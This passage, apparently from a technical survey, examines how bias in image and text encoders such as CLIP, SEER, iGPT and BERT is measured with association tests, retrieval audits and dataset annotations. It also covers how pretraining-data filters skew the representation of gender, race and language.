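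A developer cannot find that level with a probe, because a probe measures whether group information is available, not whether the classifier relies on it. A direct test of reliance would be to change a patient's sex, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the prediction changes. For chest X-rays, this test is hard even to define because sex also affects anatomy and how diseases appear, so the result would depend on which of those differences the researchers kept.

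## Tests on individual released encoders

Researchers can test which ideas a released encoder places near a group of people by feeding it selected photographs or sentences and comparing the distances between their vectors. For example, the vectors for photographs of women might be closer to those for photographs of kitchens than the vectors for photographs of men are. A probe doesn't measure these associations, only whether the vectors reveal a person's group. The tests need neither the training data nor further training, so outsiders can run them on any encoder they can download.

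### Association tests on words and sentences

The best-known test of this kind, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), is adapted from the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in psychology. In the IAT, people sort words or pictures into categories as quickly as they can. They are much faster when they have to label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than the other way round, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of how closely a person links the categories. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced WEAT, which replaces reaction times with cosine similarities between word vectors.

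WEAT compares two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as male and female names, with two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as words about careers and words about family. Each target word $w$ receives an association score, which is positive if the word lies closer to $A$ than to $B$:

$$s(w, A, B) = \mathrm{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \mathrm{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

The effect size $d$ is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

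$$d = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \mathrm{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\mathrm{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The maximum is 2.

A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce the difference. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal groups in every possible way, and recalculates the difference each time. The one-sided p-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

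Suppose that two male names have association scores of 0.10 and 0.06, and two female names have scores of 0.02 and −0.02. The averages are 0.08 and 0, and the sample standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.052, so $d$ is about 1.55, nearly twice the threshold for a large effect. But there are only six ways to divide four names into two pairs:

| Scores in the first group | Scores in the second group | Difference in averages |
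|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.06 (the real division) | 0.02, −0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.10, 0.02 | 0.06, −0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.10, −0.02 | 0.06, 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.06, 0.02 | 0.10, −0.02 | 0 |
| 0.06, −0.02 | 0.10, 0.02 | −0.04 |
| 0.02, −0.02 | 0.10, 0.06 | −0.08 |

The real division gives the largest difference of the six, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is the lowest possible with so few names. With four names in each group, there would be 70 divisions and the lowest possible p-value would be about 0.014. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns more generally that a large effect size in this test does not guarantee statistical significance.

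The effect size also ignores the scale of the scores, so it measures how cleanly the two groups separate rather than how far apart they are. If all four scores in the example were a hundred times smaller, $d$ would still be 1.55, although the groups' average scores would differ by less than 0.001. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reports that Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

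Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the test to GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from web text. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with $d = 1.50$. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with $d = 1.41$ and a p-value below $10^{-8}$. Human volunteers had shown associations in the same direction in the IAT, with effect sizes of 1.35 and 1.17. The sizes of the human and GloVe effects cannot be compared, because the human figures reflect differences between people and GloVe's reflect differences between words.

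Encoders such as BERT produce vectors for whole sentences, so May and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, put the words into plain templates, such as "This is Katie", and ran the same calculation on the sentence vectors. Of the seven encoders they tested with this Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), some older ones reproduced most of the associations found in word vectors, while BERT showed few of them.

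May and colleagues warn against concluding that BERT is less biased, because SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that there is none. Some results also made little sense. A test of whether an encoder associates men with mathematics and women with the arts should agree closely with one that replaces mathematics with science, but the two gave very different p-values for BERT and two other encoders. They suggest that the encoder may not represent the words in a set as one coherent concept, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for such models.

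The sentence tests found more significant associations than the word tests but smaller effects. This may be partly because the templates turn each name into several near-identical sentences, and the permutation test counts each one as separate evidence.

### Associations in image encoders

In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) introduced the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT), which uses WEAT's formulas with photographs as the targets and attributes. They reused the pictures from existing IATs where they could. Where an IAT used words, they looked for about five pictures of each word in Google Images or in CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled pictures. For example, they used a sunset as a pleasant image and a morgue as an unpleasant one.

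They tested SimCLRv2, the successor to SimCLR, and iGPT, an OpenAI model that learns to predict the next pixel of an image. Both learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million web photographs, without its labels. The table shows seven of their fifteen tests. A positive $d$ means the encoder has the association people typically show in the IAT.

| Groups and attributes | Images per group | iGPT, $d$ (p) | SimCLRv2, $d$ (p) |
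|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant or unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 (0.07) | 1.69 (<0.001) |
| Men and women, career or family | 40 | 0.62 (<0.01) | 0.74 (<0.001) |
| Men and women, science or liberal arts | 40 | 0.44 (0.02) | −0.10 (0.67) |
| White and Black people, tools or weapons | 6 | 0.86 (0.07) | 1.38 (<0.01) |
| Light and dark skin, pleasant or unpleasant | 7 | 1.26 (<0.01) | −0.19 (0.71) |
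| Thin and fat people, pleasant or unpleasant | 10 | 1.67 (<0.001) | −0.30 (0.74) |
| European and African Americans, pleasant or unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 (0.85) | −0.57 (0.83) |

At least one of the two encoders showed a significant human-like association in eight of the fifteen tests. Across all 30 tests (fifteen per encoder), Steed and Caliskan found thirteen significant results at a lenient threshold of 0.1, where chance alone would produce about three. Ten were still significant at the stricter threshold of 0.05, where chance would produce one or two, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. They also randomly shuffled the pictures from the flower and insect test 1,000 times, and 10.3% of the shuffled tests were significant at 0.1, close to the expected 10%.

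The choice of photographs had a large effect. In the last row of the table, which uses six pictures of each group, iGPT places African Americans slightly closer to the pleasant images, though not significantly. When Steed and Caliskan repeated the test with 40 new pictures each of White and Black people, iGPT showed a strong association between White people and pleasant images ($d = 1.16$, $p < 0.001$). Its association between men and science fell from 0.44 to zero when they used equal numbers of White and Black people. An iEAT result therefore applies to a particular set of pictures. If the photographs of one group also differ in background or lighting, the test can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the group.

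The results also depend on which layer the vectors come from. Steed and Caliskan took iGPT's vectors from the 20th of its 48 layers, because middle layers work best for classification. The features at the end of the network, which iGPT uses to predict pixels, showed very little significant bias. But when Steed and Caliskan gave iGPT five female and five male artificial faces and had it draw the rest of each picture, 52.5% of the women wore a bikini or a low-cut top. Of the men, 7.5% were shirtless or wore a low-cut top, and 42.5% wore a suit or other career clothing. There were only 40 completed pictures of each sex, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Testing only the final features could have missed this bias.

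### Label and retrieval audits of CLIP

CLIP's shared space for images and text allows a more direct test, since an auditor can compare a photograph with any word. The results depend on the choice of words. In the audit of children's faces in CLIP's own paper, adding "child" to the list of possible labels eliminated most of the cases where CLIP chose a crime-related or non-human label. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, object that audits that use text prompts cannot be repeated on encoders without a text component, which makes it hard to compare CLIP with other models.

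Another way to test CLIP is to rank faces by how well they match a description. Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) did this for 33 healthcare occupations in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*. They wrote prompts such as "Photo of a dentist", ranked the faces in FairFace by cosine similarity to each prompt, and recorded the annotated gender, race and age of the top 100. FairFace doesn't list people's occupations, so the test measures associations rather than accuracy. The researchers tested two of OpenAI's CLIP models, B/16 and B/32, and two larger models from OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction of CLIP trained on two billion image-caption pairs.

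On average across the four models, men made up 91% of the top faces for "ambulance driver", 82% for "cardiologist" and 68% for "surgeon", but only 4% for "nurse" and 2% for "nursing assistant". Indian people made up 33% of the top faces for "surgeon", and Black people 39% for "midwife", whereas equal shares for the seven races would be 14% each.

The models agreed about nurses and ambulance drivers but not about many other occupations. For "dermatologist", the average was 49% men, which looks balanced, but none of the four models was close to balance:

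| Model | Training pairs | Men among the top 100 for "dermatologist" |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/16 | 400 million, collected by OpenAI | 78% |
| CLIP B/32 | The same 400 million | 24% |
| OpenCLIP L/14 | Two billion, from the LAION-2B dataset | 81% |
| OpenCLIP H/14 | The same two billion | 13% |

B/16 and B/32 learned from the same pairs and differ mainly in the size of the patches they cut an image into. The training data alone therefore don't determine which gender a model associates with an occupation. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that an audit of one model may not hold for another.

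The percentages also make the associations look stronger than they may be, because the top 100 faces are only about 0.1% of FairFace's 108,501. If the similarity scores of men and women followed bell curves of the same width, and the men's average were a fifth of a standard deviation higher (a small effect in WEAT), men would make up about 66% of the top 0.1%, close to the figure for surgeons. A skewed ranking still matters if an employer or a picture editor looks only at the first page of results, but it does not mean that the encoder separates most men from most women.

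Siddiqui and colleagues summarise each result with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between the shares $p_i$ that a model retrieved and equal shares $b_i$:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i b_i \log\frac{b_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + b_i}{2}$$

They report that age bias was the strongest of the three, with adults aged 20 to 49 dominating nearly every occupation. This comparison isn't sound because the scores are on different scales. If all 100 faces belonged to one category, the score would be 0.22 for gender (two categories), 0.32 for age (three) and 0.48 for race (seven). Equal shares are also a questionable baseline for age. A model that picked faces at random would reproduce FairFace's own mix of ages, and would count as biased unless that mix were split equally among young, adult and old.

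Siddiqui and colleagues describe two audits that found harmful associations in CLIP. In the first, Hazirbas and colleagues found that CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, were four to seven times more likely to associate darker-skinned people with harmful labels such as "cockroach" and "pig". In the second, Hamidieh and colleagues found that CLIP disproportionately retrieves images of Middle Eastern men for the word "terrorist".

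### Gender retrieval in SEER

Goyal and colleagues trained the SEER encoders on a billion random Instagram images and present them as fairer than encoders trained on ImageNet. Their main evidence comes from a search test that Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues designed for any image encoder. For each of 2,982 faces from Casual Conversations, a program finds the face in UTKFace with the most similar vector and checks whether the recorded genders match. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues chose a search over a probe to avoid training a gender classifier, which they consider ethically questionable.

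The table gives the percentage of searches that returned a face of the same gender. The first three encoders use the same network, with about 700 million parameters. The last has 10 billion.

| Encoder | Pretraining images | Women | Men | Gap in points | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ImageNet, with labels | 67.5 | 91.8 | 24 | 58.2 |
| SwAV | ImageNet, no labels | 62.1 | 93.0 | 31 | 50.3 |
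| SEER, smaller | 1 billion from Instagram | 86.7 | 96.1 | 9 | 78.2 |
| SEER, larger | 1 billion from Instagram | 93.9 | 95.8 | 2 | 90.3 |

The figures for men hardly vary, so nearly all of the change in the gap comes from the figures for women. SwAV did worst on darker-skinned women. For them, the closest match was a woman in 50.3% of searches, little better than a random draw from UTKFace, where 48% of the faces are women. UTKFace is not balanced by skin tone, and a shortage of similar faces may have lowered this figure for every encoder. That shortage can't explain the differences between encoders, since they all searched the same faces.

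Removing the labels was not enough to close the gap for SwAV. This is unsurprising, because the features that help SwAV match two views of a photograph depend on what the photographs contain. ImageNet's categories are mostly objects and animals, and people often appear in its pictures only incidentally. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a network trained on such pictures learns features suited to objects, and that it would learn more about people from Instagram's pictures.

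Whether self-supervision widens the gap, as the table seems to suggest, is less clear. When Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues checked the ten or fifty closest faces rather than only the closest one, the gap was 25 points for the supervised encoder and 20 for the self-supervised one. Which encoder has the larger gap therefore depends on how many results the auditor counts. On either measure, both gaps are much larger than those of the Instagram encoders.

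There are almost 800 times as many Instagram images as ImageNet images, and they come from 192 countries and show more people, including more women than men. The training settings also differ, because developers had tuned SwAV for ImageNet and SEER for random web images. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues separated some of these factors by training more encoders on smaller samples from Instagram. With a million images, the share of correct matches was about the same as with ImageNet. It rose sharply with 32 million and changed little between 32 million and a billion.

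A million pictures of people brought no clear benefit, which suggests that such pictures aren't enough by themselves. The number of images seems to matter more. But the experiment has no encoder trained on 32 million or a billion pictures of objects, so it can't show whether a larger ImageNet would have worked as well. It might also be that pictures of people help only in large numbers.

The effect of model size is also unclear. The two SEER models in the table were trained on the same billion images, and the gap was 9 points for the smaller model and 2 for the larger. But among three networks trained on only a million Instagram images, the smallest gave by far the best matches. A larger network seems to help only if there are enough images to train it. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues also tested only one encoder for each combination of data and network, and acknowledge not checking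 how much the results vary between training runs.

An encoder can do well on this test by encoding gender equally well for everyone, which is almost the opposite of the independence that fair representation methods aim for, where the encoder doesn't encode gender at all. An encoder with no information about gender would return women in about 48% of searches, whoever was in the query, so it would be right for about 48% of women and 52% of men. Its matches would be useless, but its gap of 4 points would still be narrower than the smaller SEER model's.

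The larger SEER model, which performs best, fails the independence standard badly. Used as a gender classifier, the search would label 93.9% of women and 4.2% of men as women, a parity gap of 90 points from the encoder's vectors alone. The same calculation for SwAV gives 55 points, though a trained probe might extract more gender information. Which encoder is fairer depends on its use. SEER's vectors are better for a photo search that should work for everyone, but unsuitable for a company that wants to prevent its customers from sorting people by gender.

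### Harmful labels for photographs of people

SEER does not output labels, so Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder on the same part of ImageNet-22K, a larger labelled version of ImageNet, and then tested which labels it assigned to the faces in Casual Conversations. They counted a label as harmful if it was "prison" or one of a list of animals, such as "gorilla" or "swine", and the classifier gave it a confidence of at least 0.1.

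Self-supervision made a large difference on this test, even without any Instagram images. The supervised encoder gave animal labels to 6.0% of lighter-skinned women and to about 2% of each of the other three combinations of gender and skin tone. SwAV gave them to at most 0.3% of any of the four groups, and the larger SEER model to at most 0.2%. Some of the figures by age are based on very few people. For example, the smaller SEER model gave animal labels to 3.2% of people over 70, which was two of the 62 in that group.

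All four encoders gave the labels "face" and "people" to darker-skinned women more often than to darker-skinned men. For the larger SEER model, the rates were 93.0% for women and 57.2% for men. Goyal and colleagues think this may be because women appear more often in the Instagram data, but SwAV, which was trained without Instagram images, also had a wide gap (58.7% and 32.2%). Beards could partly explain the gap. The larger SEER model gave 72.6% of the darker-skinned men a label such as "beard", which may have left too little confidence for "face".

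Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues got different results when they repeated the test on MIAP, which shows people in everyday scenes instead of in close-up. The encoders trained on Instagram were now among those that gave the most harmful labels, mainly because they gave more animal labels. Self-supervised training on ImageNet still produced the fewest harmful labels. The claim that SEER is less harmful than models trained on ImageNet therefore holds for close-ups of faces, but not for photographs of people in general.

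### Household objects by income and region

Dollar Street is a collection of about 16,000 photographs of everyday objects, such as stoves and toothbrushes, from 289 homes in 54 countries. It records each household's income, so researchers can check whether a classifier recognises a stove in a poor home as reliably as in a rich one. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders on 127,000 ImageNet-22K images of the same kinds of object. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five predictions, and averaged the results by household.

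| Group | Supervised, ImageNet | SEER, smaller | SEER, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 48.3% | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| Medium income | 67.2% | 77.8% | 78.5% |
| High income | 77.9% | 86.0% | 86.6% |
| Africa | 54.2% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Asia | 65.3% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
| Americas | 70.7% | 79.5% | 81.1% |
| Europe | 76.2% | 84.6% | 85.6% |

SEER did better for every group. Goyal and colleagues emphasise that the relative improvement was largest for low-income homes, where it was 23% for the smaller model, compared with 10% for high-income homes. The difference is modest in percentage points, with the gap between high- and low-income homes narrowing only from 30 points to 27. Errors, however, fell proportionally more in high-income homes, where the smaller SEER model made 37% fewer mistakes than the supervised one, compared with 22% fewer in low-income homes. A classifier built on it is wrong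 almost three times as often in low-income homes as in high-income ones, up from 2.3 times with the supervised encoder.

The larger SEER model had the same 27-point gap, even though the increase in size had nearly eliminated the gap on the gender search. A model can evidently improve on one fairness test without improving on another.

Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues also tested a self-supervised encoder trained on ImageNet. It beat the supervised one in all income groups and regions, with larger relative gains in poorer homes, so self-supervision helped here without a change of data. It also did better than an encoder trained on a million Instagram images. Accuracy again rose with the number of images, and was still rising clearly between 32 million and a billion.

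The regional figures partly reflect income. Of the 63 African households in Dollar Street, 37 are in the low-income group and three are in the high-income group. None of the 34 European households is in the low-income group, and half are in the high-income group. An encoder with no regional bias could still do worse on the African photographs because more of them come from poor homes. Fine-tuning may also add bias, since the classifier learns what a stove looks like from ImageNet's mostly Western photographs.

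Newer encoders still have an income gap. Siméoni and colleagues report that DINOv3's performance falls by 23% from the highest to the lowest income group. For the larger SEER model, the fall is 27 percentage points, or 31% of its accuracy in high-income homes, so DINOv3 has the smaller gap on either measure. Sampling evenly across clusters of images may have helped by giving DINOv3 more examples of uncommon objects. But DINOv3 also differs from SEER in its loss and type of network, so we can't tell from this comparison which change reduced the gap.

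### Why one encoder cannot reveal causes

A test on one encoder measures the combined effect of its data, loss, network and training settings. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers need a second encoder that differs only in its data, and several training runs of each to see how much the score varies by chance. Few developers release such sets of encoders. OpenAI's CLIP B/16 and B/32, for example, learned from the same image-caption pairs, so comparing them cannot show what the data contributed.

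Steed and Caliskan attribute the associations in iGPT and SimCLRv2 to the way web photographs portray people. They cite a study of a different dataset, OpenImages, in which pictures of women are more often set in a home or hotel and pictures of men more often on industrial or construction sites. This makes their explanation plausible, but a direct test would be to change the settings in which men and women appear in ImageNet, retrain the encoders and see whether the association between gender and careers weakens. The two encoders learned from the same images but differed on skin tone, weight and science, so something other than the data must also matter. It could be the loss, the network or the input size (iGPT reads images of only 32 by 32 pixels).

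*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet et al., 2018) treats tracing a bias in word vectors to its source as a separate problem from measuring it, and develops a method for tracing it. Work on CLIP has mostly measured bias rather than traced it. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), which ran association tests on 131 models, notes that most earlier studies looked at models individually. A single score can also hide differences within one encoder if its bias varies between regions of the embedding space.

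## What pretraining datasets contain and whom filters remove

Researchers can start looking for the source of an encoder's associations in its pretraining data, if the developers publish them. OpenAI never released the 400 million image-caption pairs used to train CLIP, so most audits use open datasets built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The main ones are LAION-400M, which has about as many image-caption pairs as CLIP's dataset, and C4, a text corpus that Google built to train its language model T5. Some audits count who appears in the data and in what context. Others compare the data before and after filtering to find whose pictures and words the developers removed.

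### People in LAION-400M

Soon after LAION-400M was released, Birhane (2021) reported in *Multimodal datasets* that it contained explicit images and texts of rape and pornography, malign stereotypes and racist slurs, although its makers had already filtered it. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) extended the search for hateful content to LAION-2B-en, a successor with about two billion English image-text pairs.

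Neither dataset came with labels for the people in its images. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) added them for all 376 million LAION-400M image-text pairs they could still download in September 2022. They used an object detector to draw 277 million boxes around people, then discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels no longer agreed reliably with human ones below that size. This left 200 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

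To label gender, they had three vision-language models sort three million of the boxes into female, male, mixed (people of both genders) and unclear. They selected 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, fine-tuned a SigLIP encoder on most of them, and used it to label the rest of the dataset. To label race and ethnicity, they searched the captions for countries and terms linked to each of seven categories and had the same three models label seven million of the people found. They then trained a second classifier on 25,000 examples per category on which all three models agreed, plus 25,000 unclear ones.

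The gender classifier matched 97.2% of the labels in a held-out test set, and the race classifier matched 87.4%. These figures probably overstate accuracy on the full dataset, because the test sets also consisted of pictures on which the models had agreed. Two human annotators checked 648 images, which provides better evidence. They never disagreed with the gender classifier about whether someone was a man or a woman, only about whether a picture was mixed or unclear, for example when the classifier inferred gender from the clothes of someone mostly hidden from view.

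For race, the classifier's agreement with a human annotator averaged 0.638 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.654. The classifier therefore reproduces human perception of race about as well as a second person would, but human perception is itself unreliable. The labels people confused most included White, Latino and Middle Eastern.

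Men account for about 42% of the boxes and women for 35%. The race classifier labelled more than half of the boxes unclear and 28% White, about four times as many as the next largest group, Black. More than half of the boxes that were assigned a race are therefore labelled White.

Girrbach and colleagues then collected every image whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words, such as "burglar", "terrorist" or "arrest". They compared each group's share of these images with its usual share of the dataset, leaving out unclear and mixed cases.

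| Perceived group | Change in share among images with crime-related captions |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The changes are relative to each group's starting share, so they are hard to compare across groups. A small group can triple its share, as the Middle Eastern group did, but a group that starts with half of the images can at most double its share. White people would still be the largest group in the crime-related images, because a 22% fall from more than half leaves them with over 40%.

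A crime word in a caption also doesn't mean that the person pictured is a criminal. The list includes "prosecution" and "warrant", which could appear in the caption of a lawyer's photograph, and "battery", which could appear in the caption of a phone's. This matters less for CLIP than for a human reader, because CLIP's loss matches the whole caption to the whole image. If a lawyer's portrait has "murderer" in its caption, training still moves the portrait's representation towards that word.

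The captions' tone differed in the same direction. Among non-neutral captions, a sentiment scorer rated 33% of those for men as negative, compared with 21% of those for women. The negative share was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40%.

Text corpora have similar skews. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, traced a sample of C4's pages to their servers and found 51.3% in the United States. India, which has the second-largest English-speaking population, had only 3.4% as many pages as the US. They also counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned an ethnicity. Positive words made up 73.2% of this total in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" and 65.7% in those that mentioned "Arab". A question-answering model built on T5 also favoured Jewish people over Arab people. The gap in the text was narrower in *New York Times* articles and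 absent in Al Jazeera articles, so a curator could change it by choosing different websites.

### Predicting CLIP's gender bias from co-occurrence counts

With a gender label on every visible person, Girrbach and colleagues could test how well simple counts predict what a model learns. Take the word "sailor". They found all captions in LAION-400M that contain it and kept those whose images show only women or only men. If $F_c$ images show women and $M_c$ show men, the dataset's bias for the word $c$ is the share of women:

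$$b(c) = \frac{F_c}{F_c + M_c}$$

Next, they measured the same association in a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. They took a set $F$ of photographs of women and a set $M$ of photographs of men, and compared their vectors with the text vector of "sailor":

$$d(c) = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x \in F} \cos(x, c) - \mathrm{mean}_{y \in M} \cos(y, c)}{\mathrm{std}_{w \in F \cup M} \cos(w, c)}$$

This is WEAT's effect size with a single word in place of the two attribute sets. It is positive if the word lies closer to the women.

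They repeated both measurements for 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, each of which appears at least 100 times in the dataset. They then fitted the straight line $\alpha + \beta\, b(c)$ that best predicts $d(c)$, and calculated the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c \left(d(c) - \alpha - \beta\, b(c)\right)^2}{\sum_c \left(d(c) - \bar{d}\right)^2}$$

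where $\bar{d}$ is the average of $d(c)$ over all words. An $R^2$ of 0 would mean that the counts are useless for prediction, and 1 that they predict every word exactly.

The result was 0.71 when the photographs in $F$ and $M$ came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 when they came from two outside sets. The pattern was similar across 12 CLIP models. The fit was weaker for a second list of 356 words, probably because it contains more adjectives, which often describe things other than people.

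Girrbach and colleagues conclude that the counts predict 60–70% of the gender bias in these models. This figure is the share of the variation in bias between words, not a share of the bias itself. For example, say women appear in 30%, 50% and 70% of the images for three words. One model gives these words scores of −0.4, 0 and 0.4, and another gives them −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Both sets of scores rise linearly with the percentage of women, so $R^2$ is 1 for both, although the second model's associations are three times as strong. A high $R^2$ is therefore compatible with any amount of bias amplification.

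Several things could explain the remaining 30–40%. Girrbach and colleagues suggest indirect links, in which a word picks up an association from words that often appear with it. If "captain" often appears near "sailor", the gender skew of one could affect the other. The relationship might also be curved, but fitting curves raised $R^2$ by only one to three points. The order of the training examples or the choice of optimiser could also matter.

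Some of the gap must come from the measurements, because changing only the test photographs raised $R^2$ from 0.57 to 0.71. The counts for rare words are also noisy. About 29% of the images contain a labelled person, so at that rate a word with 100 captions would have fewer than 30 usable images, and the share of women measured from them could easily be off by ten percentage points.

The same analysis was inconclusive for race because too few words occur often enough with people who aren't White. At the dataset's average rates, a word that appears in 100 captions would accompany about two pictures of a Black person. Words for social roles accompany pictures of people more often than average, but shares calculated from even ten or twenty pictures per group would be very unstable.

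The fit for gender doesn't by itself show that the counts cause the bias, because the same society also skews the data in other ways. If most sailors in web photographs are men, then captions probably also use "he" near "sailor", and the pictures probably share decks and uniforms with other pictures of men. CLIP could learn the association from any of these, and the count would predict it equally well. Girrbach and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, show that counts from one dataset can predict gender skew in a model trained on another. Counts from LAION-400M predicted the gender balance of Stable Diffusion's pictures with an $R^2$ of 0.63 to 0.64, although the model learned from subsets of a different, larger LAION dataset.

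The gender labels could also inflate the fit, because the classifier that produces them may share stereotypes with CLIP. For example, it might label a half-hidden figure "male" because of a hard hat. The human check suggests that such cases are a minority. A proper causal test would change the number of women in pictures captioned "sailor", keep everything else the same, and retrain the model.

### How filters choose what to keep

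Developers rarely train on a raw web crawl. For text, the simplest filter is a blocklist. To make C4, Google's researchers deleted every page containing any word from a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. The list includes "sex" and "porn", so the filter removes a medical article that uses either word even once. Other blocklists contain web addresses. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million domains, mostly fraudulent or adult, combined with a score for suspicious words in the address. It adds that commonly used lists wrongly include popular blogging platforms.

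A language filter estimates the probability that a page is in English and removes the page if the estimate is below a threshold, which was 0.99 for C4. Most such filters score the page as a whole, so a bilingual page can fail even if its English is perfect.

Quality filters either apply rules, such as a minimum length, or compare a page with texts that the developers consider good, as OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 did. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt that filter from its published description. They trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl pages, using short sequences of words as features. A page's quality score is the classifier's estimate of how likely the page is to belong to the first group, so it measures resemblance to those sources rather than the merits of the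 text.

For image-caption pairs, the standard filter is CLIP itself. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, describe how the makers of the LAION datasets and of DataComp, a benchmark for dataset design, used it. With OpenAI's image encoder $f$ and text encoder $g$, they kept an image $x$ with caption $y$ only if

$$\cos(f(x), g(y)) \geq t$$

The threshold $t$ was 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B-en. DataComp's filter keeps the best-scoring 30% of pairs, which puts $t$ at 0.243 for one CLIP model and 0.281 for another. The developers chose these thresholds based on how well the resulting models performed, for instance at recognising ImageNet's categories.

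Filtering by CLIP similarity score can carry CLIP's associations into the next dataset. Suppose a crawl contains equally many photographs of male and female doctors, all captioned "doctor", and the men's photographs score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that keeps 30% of the women's photographs keeps about 37% of the men's. Men would then appear in about 55% of the filtered photographs used to train a new CLIP model.

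A learned filtering network replaces off-the-shelf CLIP with a model trained specifically to pick good image-text pairs. Hong and colleagues cite work by Fang and colleagues in which a CLIP model that was more accurate at classification didn't always select better training data. A filtering network learns what counts as a good pair from the examples its developers give it, so those examples determine which groups it drops.

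Metadata balancing selects image-text pairs using only their captions. It follows OpenAI's recipe for CLIP's training data, which matches captions to a long list of queries and caps the number of pairs for each query. Xu and colleagues reconstructed the list so that others could use it. The cap limits very common subjects and leaves rare ones untouched. But the method balances only the listed words, so pictures for the entry "doctor" can still be mostly of men, and pairs whose captions match no entry are discarded.

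DINO-type encoders learn without captions, so their developers choose training images by appearance. For DINOv2, they started with curated collections such as ImageNet-22K and retrieved the web images whose vectors were most similar to those of the curated images. For DINOv3, they added even sampling across clusters. Retrieval tends to reproduce the contents of the starting collections, including any shortage of people or places. Even sampling gives a group more weight only if its pictures form small clusters of their own rather than being scattered among large ones.

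### Whom image-text filtering removes

Hong and colleagues applied the 30% filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, the raw data of DataComp, and compared pass rates between groups. Captions containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity words. CLIP filtering doesn't target offensive language as a blocklist does, so the cause must be different. These captions may pass less often because the words describe something photographs rarely show. For example, a portrait captioned with news about same-sex marriage would get a low similarity score.

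Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face analysis software on 100,000 images and used the roughly 11,000 that contained exactly one face. Images of men outnumbered those of women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards, because images of men passed the filter at a rate 3.8 percentage points higher. Among people under 20, however, images of girls and young women were more common than those of boys and young men and passed more often.

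They call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removes more from groups that are already scarce. The pattern did not hold when they grouped the same faces by race. Images in the Black group passed most often, followed by those in the Latino, White and Asian groups, although White faces were two thirds of the total. They assigned race by comparing each face's CLIP vector with those of people who had stated their own race. The groups therefore reflect how CLIP sorts faces, and the same model also filtered the images.

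The filter also changed which words appear with which gender. Captions that contained "career" or "technology" passed more often if they also mentioned a man, and those that contained "queen" or "girl" passed more often if they also mentioned a woman. A dataset can therefore become more stereotyped even if the numbers of men and women in it hardly change.

The effect of language was larger. English made up 35.5% of the captions before filtering. The filter kept 48% of English captions and 30% of captions overall, which raises the English share to about 57%. This is unsurprising, because OpenAI trained CLIP on English. Websites from non-Western countries also had lower pass rates, and part of that difference remained when Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions.

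These differences don't prove that the filter rejects images because of the people in them. Hong and colleagues point out that some groups may appear more often on websites with careful image descriptions. A fairer filter wouldn't necessarily fix that, since the captions for other groups would still be worse. Whatever the reason, the model would still be trained on fewer examples of those groups.

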